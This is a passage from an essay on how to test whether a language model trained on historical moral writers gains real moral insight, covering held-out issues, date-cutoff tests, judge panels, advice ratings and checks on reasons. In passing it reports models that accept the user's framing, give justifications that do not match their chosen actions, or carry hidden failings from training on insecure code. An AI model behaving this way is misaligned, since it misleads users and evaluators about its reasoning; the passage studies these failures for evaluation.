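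Each issue also needs enough questions to rule out luck. If a model with no insight about child labour is right 10 per cent of the time, it has about a 3 per cent chance of getting six or more of 25 questions right. This assumes that the questions are independent, so cases from mines, farms, family shops and the stage would be better than 25 versions of one question about a cotton mill.

Every known failing needs its own score. If five questions on a 200-question test are about immigrants' right to vote, a model that has learned Stanton's contempt could get all five wrong and still score 97.5 per cent.

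To test whether the model can apply what it learned, the developer holds out a whole issue, such as child labour, by removing everything the figures wrote about it and never using it to adjust the model. Holding out only a few questions isn't enough, because the model could still learn the verdict from the remaining passages on the issue.

A present-day model would get nearly everything in the four-issue test right before being trained on Anna's writing, because its original training data includes what later generations concluded. The developer should therefore test the original model too, and credit the figures only with the difference. It also helps to train a third copy on the same amount of text by ordinary writers of the period. If that copy changes in the same way, the cause was training on old prose rather than the figures' judgement.

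### Checking the reasons

A right verdict on a held-out issue is more convincing if the model's reasons led to it. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, but none tested whether a model's verdict depended on the reasons it gave.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five parts that a tester can score separately. A model has to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement, and recognize when it needs more information. Most tests present a short case that contains only relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to identify them. A harder question about the freed woman's pay would place the husband's legal claim to it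 within several pages about the farm, the harvest and the neighbours.

A fluent explanation may still be an imitation of moral reasoning, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* calls the "facsimile problem". *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes asking critical questions about each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation will fail under such specific questioning. If the model says the woman keeps her wages because everyone owns what they earn, a tester could ask whether that also holds for a twelve-year-old, or for a wife who was never enslaved.

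Another check is to change the fact that the model's stated reason depends on. Suppose the model tells the hotel owner not to hold the cleaners' passports because doing so stops them from leaving. Its verdict should soften if each cleaner asked to keep her passport in a safe and has the only key. If the model condemns both arrangements equally, its verdict comes from something other than the stated reason.

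### The test by date

A stricter test is to train a model only on texts up to a certain year, then ask it about issues on which people later changed their minds. Luo and colleagues list historical models whose training texts stop at various years from 1875 to 1930, so suitable models already exist. If the answers from a model trained on texts up to 1875 condemned child labour more firmly than those texts did, they would show some foresight.

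The tester has to search the training texts for the later view, because a model that repeats an obscure dissenter has selected well but hasn't discovered anything. The test also needs issues on which opinion didn't change, or on which the reformers were wrong, as the many reformers who supported compulsory sterilization in 1913 were. If it covers 20 conventions that fell and 20 that deserved to survive, a model that rejects or accepts all of them gets only half the answers right. Finally, the later view isn't always better. A test with a 1790 cutoff that used the opinions of 1860 as its answer key would mark Bentham's criticism of empire as a mistake.

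Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious attempt at such a test in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tuned a small and a large Llama 3 model on each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They used 5,104 questions to place each model's values on 19 scales, such as how it chooses between competing moral rules. In the PG-Predict challenge, another model learns from each century's preferences in turn. At each step, it scores points for being close to the values of later centuries as well as the current one.

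The researchers compared following, which trains the model on the current century's preferences, with forecasting, which extends the trend of past centuries and trains on the predicted preferences. They tried both with two standard preference-training methods, RLHF and DPO. With RLHF, the best forecasting method scored 29.5 and the best following method 23.3. With DPO, following scored 31.7, the highest score in the challenge, and forecasting scored 31.3. Forecasting moral change therefore gave no advantage with DPO, the better training method.

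Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive, and they found that their historical models reflected the values of their centuries only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern text. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) argues that only training from scratch on restricted texts can ensure that a model contains no knowledge from outside the period. The scoring also ends with the twenty-first century, so it would penalize a model that lacked one of our own blind spots.

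Yakura and colleagues point out that later knowledge can still enter models trained from scratch, through prompts, search tools and safety filters, and that asking a model what it knows can't rule this out. Their experiment with Talkie tested people, not the model's foresight. After 121 participants tried to predict Talkie's moral verdicts, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among those who did the same with GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

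Nobody seems to have run a test by date on a model that combines exemplars. Las Casas would be an interesting case because he corrected himself. A developer could train one copy of a model on what he wrote up to 1542, and another on the same texts plus the Portuguese chronicles that later changed his mind. If only the second copy condemned the enslavement of Africans, it would have applied his argument to new facts, as he did. But too little text survives from before 1542 to train a capable model from scratch, and a model trained on later text would already have learned that he changed his mind.

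### No engine for moral answers

In the chess experiment, the program Stockfish could measure the models' play because it is far stronger than the players they learned from. There is no equivalent for moral answers, so people or other models have to score them, and these judges have blind spots of their own.

Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 evaluations used some reference answer anyway. These answers often come from paid online workers and sometimes from experts. But experts disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes this when discussing MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best predict what its own trainer would say.

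Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits everyday advice, where several answers may be defensible. It is less suitable for detecting new insight, because somebody has to set the acceptable range, and in the 1730s most respectable people would have put Lay's verdicts outside it.

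For settled issues, the table of figures supplies a usable answer key, and the circularity objection matters little because the aim is only to check what the model learned. The gap is at the highest level of success. Suppose a panel of judges is right about slavery, votes for women and animals, but 90 per cent of its members accept child labour. A model that is right on all four issues wins the approval of

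(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1) / 4 = 77.5 per cent

of the panel on average. A model that is right on the first three and defends child labour wins 97.5 per cent. The panel would prefer the worse model, and the developer would have no way of telling from its ratings.

### What high ratings for advice mean

People have often rated language models' moral advice highly. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, participants rated advice from GPT-4o as more trustworthy and correct than advice from a representative sample of people. They also rated its advice above that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

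Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, describe that result and report a similar comparison. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide and twenty dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release so that his answers couldn't have been in its training data. The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. When people rated one piece of advice at a time without knowing the source, they rated the model and Appiah about equally. When they had to choose between the two, they picked the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

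This is good evidence that people find the advice useful, but much weaker evidence of good judgement, partly because ratings depend on more than content. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's advice when labels identified the sources, and 46.3 per cent preferred the same advice without labels. *A moral Turing test* likewise reports that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

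Style can have a similar effect. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. GPT-4's were rated higher, but the human evaluations came from undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that the model's style explains the difference. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose was an attempt to control for style.

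Even without these effects, raters can only compare an answer with what they already believe. Readers in the 1840s would probably have found advice that assumed a wife's obedience more useful than the suffragist's advice. Most of the column's dilemmas are also problems between individuals, where tact and common sense help a lot, so a model could handle all of them well without having any insight that its readers lack.

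### Decisive but pliable

A developer without an answer key might measure something easier, such as whether the model argues well and sticks to its verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether better arguments bring better judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments at a time about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments that won.

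The model was a fair judge of arguments. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it agreed with them 78.5 per cent of the time when it had a stable preference, and 93.3 per cent of the time when theirs was strong. But its moral judgement didn't improve:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
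| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" far more and gave firmer verdicts, but it more often accepted the user's premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the question. Showing the original model four examples of firm verdicts had a similar but larger effect. With those examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1 per cent of the time, and it accepted the user's framing 29 per cent of the time.

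The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. Still, the finding matters for a model fine-tuned on a debate judge's decisions, which could learn little beyond the judge's firm tone. A tester can check for this by telling the same story from two sides. The hotel owner asks whether it is reasonable to keep the passports safe, and then a cleaner asks whether it is reasonable for the owner to keep them. A model that agrees with both is decisive but has no consistent position on the case.

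### How typical failures show

Running the test at two temperatures shows whether the model gives more probability to the insight or to the conventions of the figures' time, even when both scores look mediocre. Lowering the temperature raises the score if the insight is more probable and reduces it if the conventions are, as happens with the equal mixture of Anna, Ben and Clara.

A remaining hidden failing shows up as a difference between the model's answers to plain and unusual questions, as it did in the models trained on poisonous recipes and insecure code. A tester can ask the same question, such as who should vote, in modern English, in the language of 1869, inside a short story, and in the format of a computer program.

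Blandness is harder to notice because a bland model makes few obvious mistakes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed and much less well when opinion was split. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common values. Safety training could make this worse. *token and taboo*, a LessWrong post, raises the worry that training a model to be harmless by current norms interferes with its ability to question moral taboos, as moral progress sometimes requires.

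The tester can check for a lost insight by showing readers who know Anna's work two unlabelled answers, one from the original model and one from the model trained on her works, and asking which contains her argument. If they can't tell, the training has preserved at most her verdict, not her argument for it.

People also often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) finds that members who supported votes for women often described women as fragile or morally pure. One supporter, Charles Roberts, complained in 1913 of the "hysterical, wrong-headed action" of the suffragettes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that 13 language models, whatever their size, nearly always justified themselves in the language of mature moral principle, and that some gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose.

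Such a model passes any test on which the good reason and the bad one lead to the same answer, so the tester needs a case where they lead to different answers. For example, someone who thinks women should vote because they are purer than men has no reason to extend the vote to a woman who has been imprisoned for theft, while someone who thinks women have the same claim as men will give her the vote on the same terms as a man with the same record.
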